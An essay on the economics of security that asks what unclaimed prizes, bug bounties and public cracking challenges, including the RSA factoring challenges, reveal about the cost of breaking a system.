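# What unclaimed prizes and public challenges show about the cost of breaking a system

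## Cost to break and the case for measuring it with prizes

A public challenge is an open invitation to break a named target under stated rules, with or without a prize. Companies and researchers have issued them for ciphers, commercial software and, more recently, AI models. People have won some prizes within days, while others have gone unclaimed for years. If nobody claims a $100,000 prize for breaking a system, then breaking it presumably costs more than $100,000. In the early 2000s, a few researchers in the economics of computer security described a procedure under which something like this inference holds, but it requires much more than offering one prize and waiting a long time.

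The meaning of "breaking" depends on the target. RSA, a widely used encryption method, relies on a public number that is the product of two large secret primes, and breaking it means factoring that number. A hash function reduces a file of any length to a short fingerprint, and the usual way to break one is to find a collision, two different files with the same fingerprint. An AI model's safeguards are the training and filters that should stop it from helping with, say, a chemical weapon. An attacker breaks them with a jailbreak, an input that gets the model to produce what the safeguards should block.

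Anyone can check a factorisation by multiplying the factors, or a collision by running the hash function on both inputs, but deciding whether an AI model's answer amounts to dangerous help takes a judge and a standard. So every challenge needs a win condition, which states what an entrant must show before the organiser pays.

A bug bounty is similar to a public challenge. It is a standing offer to pay for reported flaws, often open only to approved participants. Netscape, which made an early web browser, was running one by 1995, though most large software companies adopted the idea much later. The organiser of a bug bounty expects to pay many people, while the organiser of a challenge often offers one prize and would be happy never to pay it.

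### The cheapest break

An unclaimed prize might measure a system's cost to break. Schechter (2002), in *Quantitatively Differentiating System Security*, defined this as the lowest expected cost, for anyone, of finding and using a way to defeat the system. "For anyone" means that the cheapest attacker sets the figure. If a typical engineer would need ten years to break a system and one specialist would need a weekend, the cost to break is the cost of the specialist's weekend. "Expected" means averaged over luck, so an attack that costs $1,000 a try and works one time in fifty has an expected cost of $50,000.

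Schechter took the idea from cryptographers, who estimate a cipher's strength by the price of the cheapest current equipment that can run the best known attack. An adversary can weigh that cost against the gain, so a system that nobody can break for less than $1,000 is strong enough to protect $100 from a thief who wants money. Schechter noted in a footnote that this assumes the thief can't spread the cost over ten or more thefts.

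That is a large assumption for software. Schechter and Smith, in *How Much Security is Enough to Stop a Thief*, considered thieves who use a single flaw against many installations of the same product. The cost to break must then be compared with everything the thieves can take from all of them, which for a popular program will exceed almost any reward a company would offer. Safety also depends on more than a high cost to break. Greenstadt, Malan and colleagues (2005), in *Quantitative Approaches to Software Security & Information Privacy*, listed four things that determine a system's risk: how many adversaries it has, how much they stand to gain, what risk they run, and what resources a successful attack takes, which is the part that cost to break covers.

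Schechter wanted to measure the cost to break a system because buyers could not tell a secure product from an insecure one, so developers had little reason to build secure ones. Counting security features didn't help, because rivals copied the features. Oracle had advertised its products as "unbreakable", but new vulnerabilities came to light. A cost to break in dollars would let buyers compare products.

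In *Pricing Security*, first presented at a workshop in 2000, Camp and Wolfram (2004) treated poor security as an externality, a harm that falls partly on people other than the one who causes it. Pollution is the standard example, and governments had begun to deal with it by creating permits that firms could trade. Camp and Wolfram proposed pricing flaws in the same way, through a market in vulnerability credits.

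Schechter agreed that vulnerabilities were a good thing to trade in but disliked most of the rest of Camp and Wolfram's proposal. The credits would need a common unit of harm. Camp and Wolfram had suggested the processing power of the compromised machine, but its network connection or the information on it might matter more. He also thought that penalties for people who failed to secure their home computers were politically hopeless. Under his alternative, which needed no government, anyone could offer money for a break in their own product or, without permission, in a competitor's.

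### A ceiling and a floor

Suppose a firm offers $5,000 for the first report of a flaw in a rival's product, together with an exploit (a working program that uses the flaw), and someone collects the money. Schechter reasoned that this person would also have sold to a criminal for $5,000, so that amount is an upper bound on the cost to break the rival's product, and the true cost is probably lower.

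A prize can understate what a criminal would have to pay, because many people who would sell a flaw to a respectable company would refuse a criminal or charge extra for the legal risk. A criminal also can't advertise a reward to thousands of strangers. If a thousand entrants spend ten hours each and one of them succeeds, the crowd effort, meaning the total hours of everyone who tried, is a better guide to what a lone attacker should expect to spend than the winner's ten hours. The dollar figure is therefore only a rough estimate of the cost of a break, though a successful entry does prove that the system can be broken.

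A lower bound on the cost to break takes more work. The firm offers a reward for each distinct flaw in its own product, repairs each one as it is reported, and continues until the reports stop. Anyone who believes they can find a flaw for less than the reward has a reason to look for it, and earns more by reporting it than by selling it to a criminal who offers less. Once the reports have stopped and the firm has repaired every flaw it knows about, it can claim, according to Schechter, that the product's cost to break is at least the reward.

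An invented example shows why the repeated payments and the repairs matter. Suppose a product has four flaws, which would cost their best-placed finders $50, $300, $900 and $5,000 to find. The cost to break is $50. A standing reward of $1,000 brings in the three cheapest flaws, the firm fixes them, and the reports stop. The cheapest remaining break costs $5,000, so it is true that breaking the product costs at least $1,000. With a single prize of $1,000, the contest would end when somebody reported the $50 flaw. If the firm then repaired that flaw, the cost to break would be $300, but nobody would have a reason to report the $300 flaw. If the firm repaired nothing, the cost would still be $50.

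A firm could use both bounds to show that its product was more secure than a competitor's, if the lower bound on its own product's cost to break was higher than the upper bound on the competitor's. Schechter noticed that if the competitor learned of the flaw behind the exploit the firm had bought, it would fix the flaw, and the firm would have paid for its rival's testing. He proposed that a trusted third party confirm that the firm had bought a real exploit at the price it named, without passing on the details.

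The procedure is also expensive. In the example above, the firm pays $3,000 for flaws that cost their finders $1,250. Schechter proposed starting the reward low and raising it until someone claims it. The tester who can find a flaw at the lowest cost would like to wait for more money, but once the reward exceeds the next-lowest tester's cost, that tester could profitably claim it first. Competition therefore keeps the payment near the real cost, and the prices paid for the latest flaws provide a running estimate of the cost to break the system. A second paper, *How to Buy Better Testing* (Schechter 2002), develops this idea by using the market price of finding, demonstrating and reporting a defect as the measure of a product's quality.

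### One prize and no claims

Schechter's example of an early attempt at this kind of measurement was RSA, the company behind the cryptosystem, which offered up to $200,000 for breaking its keys. He wrote that the offer placed a "reassuring lower bound" on the cost to break and may have helped the industry settle on RSA's system. That assessment was generous by the standard he set out a page later, because a prize for factoring a number is paid only once. There is no series of distinct flaws to find and repair, and reports could not cease because there were never any.

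The main trouble with a single unclaimed prize is that it has no record of earlier claims. The lack of repairs matters less, since RSA's defenders could fairly reply that there is nothing to repair when nobody has claimed. In Schechter's procedure, reports stop after a series of payments, which show that capable people had heard of the offer, that the rules let them in, that the firm paid up, and that the money was worth somebody's time. When reports stop after forty such payments, the likeliest explanation is that the flaws that cost little to find have run out. When there are no reports from the first day, that explanation fits equally well, but so does the explanation that nobody competent looked. Choosing between them depends on premises about who knew of the prize, what a claim was worth to them, which attacks the rules admitted, whether a successful attacker would come forward, and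 whether anything has changed since.

A claimed prize is stronger evidence than an unclaimed one. One working exploit or factored number shows that the system can be broken, no matter how many other people failed or never entered. A lower bound on the cost means that nobody anywhere could have broken the system for less. It is false if even one specialist could have done so but missed the announcement. The prize goes unclaimed whether she tried and failed or never heard of it, so the lack of a claim can't distinguish the two cases.

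An unclaimed prize is somewhat better evidence that a system is costly to break if the reward has been raised. In *Vulnerability Discovery & Software Security*, a Cambridge doctoral dissertation, Ozment (2007) argued that a rising price corrects itself for the number of people searching, because a higher price draws more searchers, and that a price that stays high is therefore a reliable indicator. This argument applies only when the price rises, since a fixed prize that was too small to attract anyone in its first year will usually still be too small in its fifth.

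### The bug auction

Three years earlier, Ozment (2004) had examined the scheme in detail in *Bug Auctions* and pointed out that Schechter's market was an auction. In a Dutch auction, the price starts high and falls until a buyer accepts it. Schechter's market is a Dutch auction in reverse. The software maker is the only buyer, and the price starts low and rises until a seller accepts it. After each sale, the price returns to its minimum and starts rising again.

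In Ozment's worked example, a company starts with a reward of $100 and pays a tenth of the current reward for minor defects. After fourteen days without a report, the reward stands at $436 and the company releases its product. (Ozment gives the rate of increase as $1 a day, but his sums only work at $1 an hour.) The company then restarts the reward at $250, for security flaws only. Testers report four, which the company fixes. After thirty-two days without another report, the reward reaches $1,018 and the company sends out press releases. The unclaimed $1,018 is worth advertising because the company has recently paid four testers.

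Drawing on auction theory, Ozment focused on getting testers to enter. Bidders in an ordinary sale know roughly what they want and what it is worth, but a tester must learn the product and search it, and may find nothing to sell. Since one additional bidder can be worth more to an auctioneer than any fine-tuning of the rules, he suggested a high opening reward to attract testers, public credit for finders, and a promise to keep the auction going for a minimum time or a minimum sum, with a third party holding the money.

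He also found two attacks that he thought Schechter had treated too lightly. In the first, a tester reports a flaw, collects the reward, and then sells it to criminals as a flaw that has been reported but not yet repaired. Ozment suggested holding back part of the reward if attacks appeared before the patch, but he conceded that this doesn't solve the problem. The second is collusion, where testers might agree to withhold the flaws they find until the price rises, or an engineer might plant a flaw for a friend to find.

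His defence against a ring of testers was to keep the number of testers secret, so that no ring could be confident it had no competition. This makes sense for the company, but outsiders who see an unclaimed reward would first want to know how many people had been looking. Ozment noted that under Schechter's rules even the company doesn't know the number.

Beyond the attacks he listed five fundamental problems, which his conclusion counts as four:

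- Expense. A company that advertises a $20,000 reward has to pay it every time, and release tends to bring a flurry of new reports as customers use the product in settings the testers never tried.
- Reputation. Customers may take a stream of patches as a sign of a bad product, and a competitor who never looked for flaws can boast of having none.
- The loss of free testing. Security analysts had been reporting flaws for nothing.
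- Copying. Testers need full access to the product, and some would sign up just to get it.
- Doubt about the point of the exercise. Eric Rescorla had argued that finding vulnerabilities does not reduce the total cost of security breaches.

The flurry after release weakens the evidence that an unclaimed reward provides. A reward can go unclaimed for months because the testers have found all they can in their own setup, and the product can still turn out to have many flaws once other people run it.

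Rescorla's objection would also undermine the rising reward. If flaws are scattered at random through a program, as he assumed, a tester who finds one need not worry that anyone else will find it, and can wait as long as she likes for the reward to rise. Ozment assumed instead that some flaws are easier to find than others, so several people will tend to find the same ones. His dissertation later reported strong anecdotal evidence that people working independently do find the same flaws, which supports his assumption but doesn't settle the question.

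Even when everything works, the unclaimed reward only approximates the cost to break, as Ozment granted in a footnote. A claimant also bears transaction costs and risk, so the reward can overstate the cost of the break itself. If a break costs $800 to find and $300 in paperwork, delay and legal worry to hand in, a $1,000 reward will go unclaimed, and the firm will announce a floor of $1,000 for a system that an attacker can break for $800. Ozment judged the approximation good enough for his purpose, which was mostly to compare products, but using the reward as an absolute measure of strength requires more accuracy.

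The market for flaws that developed differed from both designs. Greenstadt and colleagues reported that one small firm, iDefense, had until recently been the only buyer of vulnerability reports, and that a competitor, TippingPoint, appeared in 2005. Camp, in *The State of Economics of Information Security*, observed that these buyers sold security services and did not make the software. Once they had protected their own subscribers, they had some incentive to let a flaw leak, to show everyone else what a subscription was worth. Their purchases could set an upper limit on the cost to break a product, but a lower limit would have required the maker to repair every flaw and keep paying until the reports stopped.

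A floor on the cost to break a product can also become wrong even if the product doesn't change. Ozment warned in the dissertation that a new type of vulnerability, or a new tool for detecting vulnerabilities, can quickly make such estimates obsolete.

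## When silence is evidence

An unclaimed prize shows that a product is costly to break only if five premises hold.

- Awareness. People capable of breaking the product knew about the offer.
- Incentive. Claiming the prize was worth their while.
- Coverage. The rules admitted the attacks that matter, meaning those a real adversary would use.
- Disclosure. Anyone who succeeded would have claimed the prize, and the public would have heard of it.
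- Stability. Neither the product nor the known methods of attack have changed since.

In *The Fallacy of Cracking Contests*, the cryptographer Bruce Schneier (1998) imagined offering $10,000 to the first person to break into his house and steal a book. If the book is still there at the deadline, the house may be insecure anyway. Perhaps no capable burglar heard of the contest (a failure of awareness), or the burglars had other things to do (a failure of incentive). Perhaps one of them couldn't get through the door but forged the title and now owns the house, which doesn't count as a win under the rules (a failure of coverage). Or perhaps a burglar did get in and plans to return when the house holds something worth more than $10,000 (a failure of disclosure).

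None of the burglars in the story illustrates stability, but we could add one who buys a better lock pick next year. In the same issue of Schneier's newsletter, a reader quoted him as saying that a successful electronic commerce system would probably stay in use for ten years or more and would have to withstand smarter attackers and faster computers.

His formal case against contests gave three reasons: unfair rules, uncontrolled analysis and weak incentives. In *Re: The Fallacy of Cracking Contests*, someone on the cypherpunks mailing list added a fourth, that entrants good enough to succeed will often do better to wait until the product ships and then use what they have learned.

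The complaint that contest rules are unfair is that they leave some attacks untested. Cryptanalysts, who try to break ciphers, normally assume that an attacker knows everything about a system except the secret key. They also count partial results, such as an attack that is too slow to use but shows a cipher to be weaker than its designers claimed. Contest organisers tend to fix in advance what entrants can see and to accept only one kind of success. The firm Jaws Technologies published an encrypted file, kept its algorithm secret, and offered a prize for the original text. Most academic cryptanalysts lack the skills to reconstruct a secret algorithm, and Schneier, who found the work tedious, said they never bother to analyse such systems. He listed several ciphers, including the one on DVDs, that were broken within months of their algorithms becoming public, though some had been in wide use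 for years. Nobody won the contest for the cipher FEAL, but cryptographers later broke it repeatedly.

Narrow rules also drive people away. In *Bug Hunters' Perspectives on the Challenges and Benefits of the Bug Bounty Ecosystem*, Akgul, Eghtesad and colleagues (2023) asked 159 bug bounty hunters to rate what matters when they choose a programme. Scope, meaning which systems they may test and which flaws count, ranked above the reward. Many hunters take a wide scope as a sign that there is more to find.

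### When an attempt is worth making

Schneier calculated that at $125 an hour, which he called conservative for a competent cryptanalyst, a $10,000 prize pays for two weeks of work, too little even to dig through the code. A $100,000 prize pays for 800 hours, and he thought it might be worth a look. A $1 million prize starts to become interesting, but most companies can't afford one. These figures assume the analyst wins and gets paid, but he pointed out that the analyst may find nothing, lose the race to somebody else, or face a company that doesn't pay.

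Adding those risks gives an entry condition. A capable person tries for the prize only if

q·V + R − L − c > O

V is the prize, and q is the chance of collecting it, which requires finding a break, being first and getting the organiser to pay. R is the expected gain in reputation, L is the expected legal cost, and c is the cost of the attempt in time and money. O is the outside option, the gain from the best other use of the same time. If c already counts those hours at the market rate, O should include only what the alternative pays above that rate; otherwise the hours are counted twice. For the attempt to be worthwhile, the prize has to exceed (c + L + O − R) divided by q.

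Suppose an attacker can make an attempt for $15,000 and succeeds half the time. She needs two attempts on average, so the cost to break is $30,000, assuming nobody else can do it for less. Suppose also that R, L and O are zero. If she always collected the prize when she succeeded, any prize above $30,000 would be worth trying for. But if a successful entrant is first and gets the money only half the time, q is one quarter and she needs a prize above $60,000. A $50,000 prize is then worth $12,500 to her per attempt, less than the attempt costs, so she doesn't enter. The prize goes unclaimed, and the company announces that a break costs more than $50,000, which is at least $20,000 too high.

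The example only partly explains an unclaimed prize if she collects half the time because of rivals, since she can lose the race only if somebody else wins it. If all the entrants are as good as she is and a random draw decides between those who succeed, a lone entrant collects half the time, each of two entrants 37.5% of the time, and each of three about 29%. At $50,000, two entrants can each expect a profit but three can't, so two enter, and somebody claims the prize three times in four. Fear of rivals can keep a prize unclaimed only if everybody stays out because they expect competitors who have also stayed out. That can happen, since entrants in most contests can't see each other. But distrust of the organiser can keep a prize unclaimed even when nobody is mistaken about the competition. If everyone expects the company to reject half of all valid claims, a $50,000 prize attracts nobody.

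Researchers often distrust the sponsors of prizes and challenges. Schneier wrote that cryptanalysts doubted whether unknown sponsors would judge results fairly. Akgul and colleagues surveyed bug hunters 25 years later and found that the two worst problems were companies that answered slowly or not at all and companies that paid less than the hunters expected.

The legal term, L, can also be large. *Hacking for good* (Sridhar and Ng, 2021) cites a survey of 1,698 leading researchers on HackerOne, a platform that connects companies with outside hackers. Nearly a quarter had at some point withheld a flaw for fear of liability, because the company had no policy on how to report one. These hackers had already spent c and found the flaw, and L alone was enough to keep them quiet.

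Reputation has the opposite effect. If an attempt were worth $10,000 in reputation to the attacker in the example, she would enter for any prize above $20,000, which is less than the cost to break. Suppose we know she values the reputation that highly, and she still ignores a $25,000 prize. An attempt must then cost her more than $16,250, and a break more than $32,500. An unclaimed prize can therefore be lower or higher than the cost to break, so its size is a poor guide to that cost until someone has estimated the other terms.

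This helps explain why Schneier made an exception for the RSA challenges, which asked entrants either to factor numbers or to find a key by trying every possibility. He considered them fair and good. He thought they worked because researchers were already interested in these problems and the contests drew attention to them, not because of the prize money. Someone who plans to factor large numbers anyway has accepted the cost c for other reasons, and her outside option is to do the same work without a prize, so a small sum is enough to get her to send in the answer.

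Cordian, in another reply on the cypherpunks list, thought the small prizes were deliberate. A company wants to know what existing methods can do to its cipher and has almost no interest in paying for new research that would destroy it. So it offers a few thousand dollars for factoring a number slightly larger than the last one, rather than $10 million for a revolutionary algorithm. On that account, an unclaimed prize in a good contest is evidence about existing methods as people already use them, but hardly any evidence about what a well-funded search for new ones would find.

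### Whether more money brings more effort

If the entry condition is roughly right, raising a reward should bring in more work. Bug bounties offer a way to check.

Economists measure how supply responds to price as an elasticity, the percentage change in supply divided by the percentage change in price. Sridhar and Ng estimated it from HackerOne's records between August 2014 and January 2020, using more than 3,800 monthly counts of the valid reports each programme received. Their estimate was 0.1 to 0.2 at the median, so a 10% higher bounty goes with only 1% to 2% more reports. They thought this was probably an underestimate, because they had no measure of how severe the flaws were. HackerOne's managers told them that newcomers cared little about price because they wanted exposure, while the best hackers cared a good deal.

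Google supplied a better test in July 2024, when it raised the top reward in its main bounty programme from $31,337 to $101,010. Its rewards had not changed much since 2013. *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties* (Wang, Banchio and colleagues, 2025) compares reports from before the change with those from the six months starting in July. The number of flaws that Google's reviewers rated high or critical rose by only 55%, although the average payment for them more than tripled. That is an elasticity of 0.24, not far above Sridhar and Ng's range. Reports of exceptional quality responded more strongly, rising from 1.5 a month to 4.7 while their average payment rose by 157%, an elasticity of 1.34. For flaws in the most sensitive systems, where a failure would have global impact, the elasticity was 7.24. The confidence interval for that last figure is wide, from 2.2 to 32, because such flaws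 are rare.

The higher rewards attracted a small group of very productive new researchers, though no more newcomers joined each month than before. Researchers who had been in the programme for years also found more of the valuable flaws. Wang and colleagues suggest that there are two groups: incidental researchers, who come across a flaw while using a product and report it if the payment is worth the trouble, and professionals, who live on this work and go where the pay is best. They caution that some other change in the same months may have caused the results, although two Google programmes that kept their old rewards showed no comparable increase.

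An unclaimed prize would be misleading if professionals had not tried for it, so the Google result matters here. One explanation, which favours the companies that advertise unclaimed prizes, is that the flaws cost between $31,337 and $101,010 to find, so reports arrived once the reward exceeded the cost. Another is that many of the flaws were always cheap to find, but the people who could find them had better-paid work elsewhere. Reports would increase in either case. Wang and colleagues could not tell the two apart because they had no data on how many hours the researchers spent or what else they could have earned.

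Google paid more than $17 million across all its programmes in 2025, over 40% more than in 2024, according to its *VRP 2025 Year in Review*. The number of paid researchers rose far less, from 660 to 747, according to the news site Heise. That is consistent with a small group responding strongly to money, but AI tools for writing bug reports also spread in 2025, so the totals can't isolate the effect of pay.

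Hunters describe their own motives a little differently. Akgul and colleagues turned hunters' ratings into scores, so that the chance of a hunter ranking one factor above another is the first factor's score divided by the sum of both scores. Among the benefits of bug hunting, money scored 0.191 and learning 0.170, so a hunter would rank money above learning about 53% of the time. Reputation was one of the least important motivators, so R may not make up for a small V. But most of these hunters were under 30, and more than half spent under ten hours a week on bounties. Schneier's cryptanalysts, who could publish a paper on a successful attack, had more to gain from reputation.

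The number of searchers also matters, apart from what each one earns. Maillart, Zhao and colleagues (2018), in *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow*, studied 35 public programmes on HackerOne. The number of flaws found rose as the 1.10 power of the number of researchers enrolled, so doubling the crowd brought slightly more than double the finds. As a researcher found more flaws in one programme, the rewards went up, but her chance of finding another fell faster, so she did better to move to a newer one. Maillart and colleagues also found that new launches took reports away from older programmes. Sridhar and Ng found no significant effect and suspected reverse causality in the earlier work, since companies may launch programmes when they see existing ones doing well. But that bias would tend to hide the loss of reports, so it doesn't explain Maillart's result. If the result holds,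 a challenge that opens with a burst of publicity and stays up for years gets most of its attention in the first weeks, and the later years of silence add much less evidence than their length suggests.

Bug bounties have also become harder to enter. *Bug Bounty Programs in the AI Era* (Oyama, Kamba and Ota, 2026) lists the rules that platforms and companies have introduced since 2023, largely to reduce the number of poor AI-generated reports: deposits, caps on submissions, identity checks, and demands for a working demonstration of each flaw. The maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, ended their bounty in January 2026. In the paper's model, researchers join until the expected payoff just covers the cost of taking part. With the chosen parameters, a rise in that cost shrinks the pool of experts from about 26 to about 9 while the bounty stays the same. Attackers don't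 use the platform, so the rise doesn't affect them. The result is theoretical, with no new data, but its direction is hard to dispute, and it means that a bounty can receive few or no reports because its entry rules changed.

Private programmes have fewer searchers by design. *Merchants of vulnerabilities* (Gal-Or, Hydari and Telang, 2026) models a race in which ethical and malicious hackers look for the same flaw and the company pays only for the first valid report. In that model, a company that maximises profit invites fewer experts than the number of attackers it expects, so when it receives no reports, the silence comes from a smaller group than the one it is worried about.

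### How far silence should move a belief

Schneier was right that his burglary contest "proved nothing", but it provided some evidence, and probability theory gives a way to measure how much.

Suppose there is a prize for breaking each of 200 systems, of which 100 are weak and 100 strong. One capable team would claim the prize on 19% of the weak systems and none of the strong ones, leaving prizes unclaimed on 81 weak systems and 100 strong ones. Someone who thought a system had a 50% chance of being weak should therefore lower that estimate to 81 in 181, or 45%, if its prize goes unclaimed.

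A figure as low as 19% does not require an incompetent team. Suppose there is an 80% chance that the team hears of the prize, a 50% chance that it then finds the prize worth its time, an 80% chance that the rules admit the attack it would use, and a 90% chance that it would come forward after succeeding. Give it two chances in three of actually breaking a weak system if it tries. Multiplied together, these come to 19%. None of the premises has failed outright. Each is merely a bit doubtful, and the doubts compound. (Stability is missing from the product because it governs whether the result still applies later.)

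If ten teams acted independently, the chance that all of them would stay silent on a weak system would be 0.81^10, or about 12%. Their silence would be respectable evidence, lowering the probability that the system is weak to about 11%.

Real teams aren't independent. They face the same rules and prize, learn their methods from the same papers, and may all have missed the announcement or heard bad things about the sponsor. Suppose there is a 50% chance that some shared obstacle keeps every team from claiming the prize, and that without the obstacle each team has a 38% chance of claiming it. Each team's overall chance is still 19%, as before.

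| Silent teams | Chance the system is weak, teams independent | Chance the system is weak, obstacle shared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% | 45% |
| 3 | 35% | 38% |
| 10 | 11% | 34% |
| 30 | 0.2% | 33% |

With a shared obstacle, the estimate never drops below one third, however many teams there are. Once it nears that limit, an organiser who wants stronger evidence should stop recruiting and look for the obstacle by widening the rules, raising the prize, or having someone entrants trust hold the money.

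The conclusion also depends on how weak people thought the system was to begin with. Cryptographers have reason to be suspicious of a secret algorithm from an unknown company. Someone who starts out 90% sure that it is weak will still see a 52% chance of that after ten independent teams have stayed silent. If a company starts by offering a prize without publishing its design, that silence is nearly the only evidence that the algorithm is strong.

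### Counting the hours

A clean result from one expert team can be stronger evidence than the silence of the whole crowd in the table. Suppose somebody pays experts to examine a system, gives them full access, and can expect them to find and report any serious weakness nine times in ten. If they find nothing, the estimated chance of a serious weakness falls from 50% to 9%. Schneier recommended something close to this in place of contests. He argued that trust in ciphers such as DES and RSA comes from years or decades of analysis by peers, who did the work because the systems were interesting or widely used. His own contest paid for analysis, offering $10,000 for the best criticism of Twofish, a cipher his firm was promoting, whether or not anyone broke it. Even without a break, the winning entry would show how far the best attack had got.

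A simple bound shows how much trust a given amount of unsuccessful analysis justifies. Suppose that successes arrive at a constant average rate, so that an hour of work is as likely to produce a break at the end of the contest as at the start. If the mean time to a success is M hours, the chance of seeing none in T hours is e^(−T/M), which falls to 5% when T is about three times M. So after T hours without a success, one can say with 95% confidence that the mean is at least about T/3. After 3,000 hours, the bound is 1,000 hours per success, or $125,000 at Schneier's $125 an hour. The 95% means that if breaks came more often than once in 1,000 hours, a silence this long would happen less than 5% of the time.

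The bound depends only on hours worked, not on the size of the prize, so an organiser who records those hours can make a claim about how much work a break takes, however small the prize. Few organisers of open contests do this, and the hours are hard to add up. Schneier asked whether ten people who each work 100 hours to win a contest amount to 1,000 hours of analysis, or whether they all tried the same things. The bound is 333 hours if their efforts were truly separate, but only 33 if they all did the same work, because T is then 100.

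Short efforts can miss attacks that need long preparation. Schneier thought two weeks was too short to get through the code of a typical product. Three hundred people who try for ten hours each spend 3,000 hours in total, but if the only workable attack takes 100 hours of preparation, none of them could have found it, so their failure is no evidence about whether that attack exists.

The chance of success per hour may also fall with time instead of staying constant. Maillart and colleagues found that the rate of discoveries falls after a programme opens, roughly as 1 over t to the power 0.4. They counted reports by calendar time, so the exponent doesn't strictly apply to a first break per hour of work, but it serves as an illustration. If the chance of success per hour fell that way, 3,000 silent hours would support a mean of only about 720 hours. Half of all attackers might succeed within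 about 260 hours, compared with 690 under the constant rate. Early hours are the most productive under this assumption, so a fresh attacker with a new idea has better prospects than you would infer from the tired crowd's record.

Even with perfect records, T/3 describes the average searcher among those who took part, whereas Schechter defined the cost to break by the cheapest attacker anywhere. If students spent 3,000 hours on a contest, the resulting bound holds only for students. Ozment's warning about new tools also applies to that bound, since Oyama and colleagues write that large language models have reduced the effort needed to find flaws.

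## The RSA numbers

The factoring contests that Schneier exempted from his criticism began with a single number in 1977 and continued with a list of numbers from 1991. People were still factoring numbers from that list in September 2026. The numbers that people factored provide a good deal of evidence about the strength of RSA, but the unfactored ones provide little because the prizes were small compared with the cost of winning them.

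### Why factoring breaks a key

An RSA public key consists of an exponent e and a modulus n = p × q, where p and q are secret primes. A sender turns the message into a number m and computes c = m^e mod n, the remainder when m^e is divided by n. The key's owner recovers m by computing c^d mod n, where d is the private exponent, chosen so that d × e leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by (p − 1)(q − 1).

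Suppose p is 5 and q is 11, so that n is 55 and (p − 1)(q − 1) is 40. If e is 3, then d is 27, because 3 × 27 = 81, which is one more than 2 × 40. The message 2 encrypts to 2³ = 8, and 8^27 mod 55 decrypts it back to 2. An eavesdropper who sees 55 and 3 needs (p − 1)(q − 1) to work out d. Finding it is equivalent to factoring n, which is easy for 55, but nobody has published a way to factor a 617-digit modulus.

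Factoring is enough to break a key, but it may not be necessary. Atkins, Graff and colleagues, who solved the 1977 challenge, made this point in a footnote to *The Magic Words Are Squeamish Ossifrage* and added that they knew of no faster published way to decrypt a message.

### RSA-129

Martin Gardner described RSA in his August 1977 *Scientific American* column. Its inventors, Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman, supplied a 129-digit modulus and an encrypted English sentence, and offered $100 to the first person to decrypt it. Rivest estimated that factoring a 125-digit number of the same kind would take at least 40 quadrillion years. He assumed the best algorithm then known, running on a machine that could multiply two such numbers and take the remainder in a nanosecond.

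The solvers found the factors on 2 April 1994, with about 600 volunteers running the software on more than 1,600 machines. The decrypted message was "The magic words are squeamish ossifrage". The $100 offer had expired on 1 April 1982, but nobody involved remembered the date until after the solvers had read the message. The solvers gave the $100 to the Free Software Foundation.

They used the quadratic sieve, which looks for two different numbers whose squares leave the same remainder when divided by the number being factored. For 91, the numbers 10 and 3 work, because 10² = 100 leaves 9, which is 3². So 91 divides 10² − 3², which equals (10 − 3)(10 + 3), or 7 × 13, the factors of 91. For large numbers the search has two steps. In the sieving step, many machines work separately to collect "relations", partial results that are useless alone. In the matrix step, one powerful computer finds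 combinations of relations that yield matching squares. Sieving for RSA-129 took a little under 220 days and produced more than eight million relations, and the main part of the matrix step took 45 hours. The first three combinations gave only 1 and the number itself as factors, and the fourth gave the two primes.

Atkins and colleagues also tried to reconstruct Rivest's estimate, since he couldn't recall how he had reached it. His forty quadrillion years, at a billion multiplications a second, is about 1.3 × 10^33 multiplications. The fastest method with a published analysis in 1977, Pollard's rho method, would have needed at most a tenth of that, so they suspected that Rivest had miscounted a zero.

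The slip mattered far less than Rivest's assumption that factoring methods would stay the same. On his imaginary machine, the newer elliptic curve method would probably have found the factors in two months, 240 quadrillion times faster than he had estimated, and the quadratic sieve might have taken less than a day. His hardware assumption was generous, since such a machine was still hard to imagine in 1994. But he hadn't foreseen hundreds of strangers pooling ordinary computers. Arjen Lenstra, who wrote the sieving software at the telephone research company Bellcore, said this had been "unimaginable" in 1977, in a statement posted to the Cypherpunks mailing list (1994).

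By 1993 the message had gone unread for sixteen years, but this did not support Rivest's figure. The message would also have gone unread if a few hundred people could have decrypted it in eight months, because nobody had organised them and $100 was too little to make anyone do the work.

### The list of 1991 to 2007

RSA Laboratories, the research arm of the company that sold the cryptosystem, opened the RSA Factoring Challenge in March 1991 to encourage research into factoring. It published numbers of 100 to 500 decimal digits, named by their length in digits, and set prizes by a complicated formula. In 2001 the company replaced them with eight numbers, named by their length in bits, and offered fixed prizes. Trei (2001) told other cryptographers in *RSA Security announces new Factoring Challenges* that his employer hoped the much higher prizes would "spur new research".

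The prizes in the table come from Weisstein's *RSA-200 Factored* (2005). The dates come from MathWorld's *RSA Number*, except the one for RSA-896, which comes from a 2026 announcement. The company ended the challenge in 2007.

| Number | Decimal digits | Prize | Factored | Prize paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RSA-576 | 174 | $10,000 | December 2003 | Yes |
| RSA-640 | 193 | $20,000 | November 2005 | Yes |
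| RSA-704 | 212 | $30,000 | July 2012 | No, withdrawn |
| RSA-768 | 232 | $50,000 | December 2009 | No, withdrawn |
| RSA-896 | 270 | $75,000 | September 2026 | No, withdrawn |
| RSA-1024 | 309 | $100,000 | Not yet | |
| RSA-1536 | 463 | $150,000 | Not yet | |
| RSA-2048 | 617 | $200,000 | Not yet | |

Cost and prize money don't fully explain which RSA numbers people factored first. RSA-704 stayed unfactored for two and a half years after a team had factored the larger and harder RSA-768. RSA-150, from the original list, wasn't factored until 2004, although RSA-155 had been factored in 1999. In May 2005, Jens Franke's group factored RSA-200, which no longer carried a prize, while the smaller RSA-640 still carried one of $20,000. The group collected that prize in November.

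People who factor large numbers wanted to set records, so a number that wouldn't set one could sit untouched for years. An unclaimed prize of $20,000 or $30,000 therefore does little to show whether a number was too expensive to factor or just too dull to attempt.

### Prize against cost

Thorsten Kleinjung and his colleagues factored RSA-768 in December 2009, too late to claim its $50,000 prize. The work took the equivalent of 2,000 years on a single 2.2 GHz processor core, according to Scientific American's *Record 232-digit number from cryptography challenge factored*. Factoring RSA-250, a 250-digit, 829-bit number, took about 2,700 core-years in 2020. Sieving took 2,450 of those and the matrix took 250, according to Schneier on Security's *RSA-250 Factored* (2020).

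The price of a core-year is harder to pin down. Factoring RSA-240 and solving a related problem took about 4,000 core-years in all. John D. Cook's *New RSA factoring challenge solved* (2019) gives a guess of "somewhere in the six figures" for renting the machines to do a similar job, which means $100,000 to just under $1 million. That works out to between $25 and $250 per core-year.

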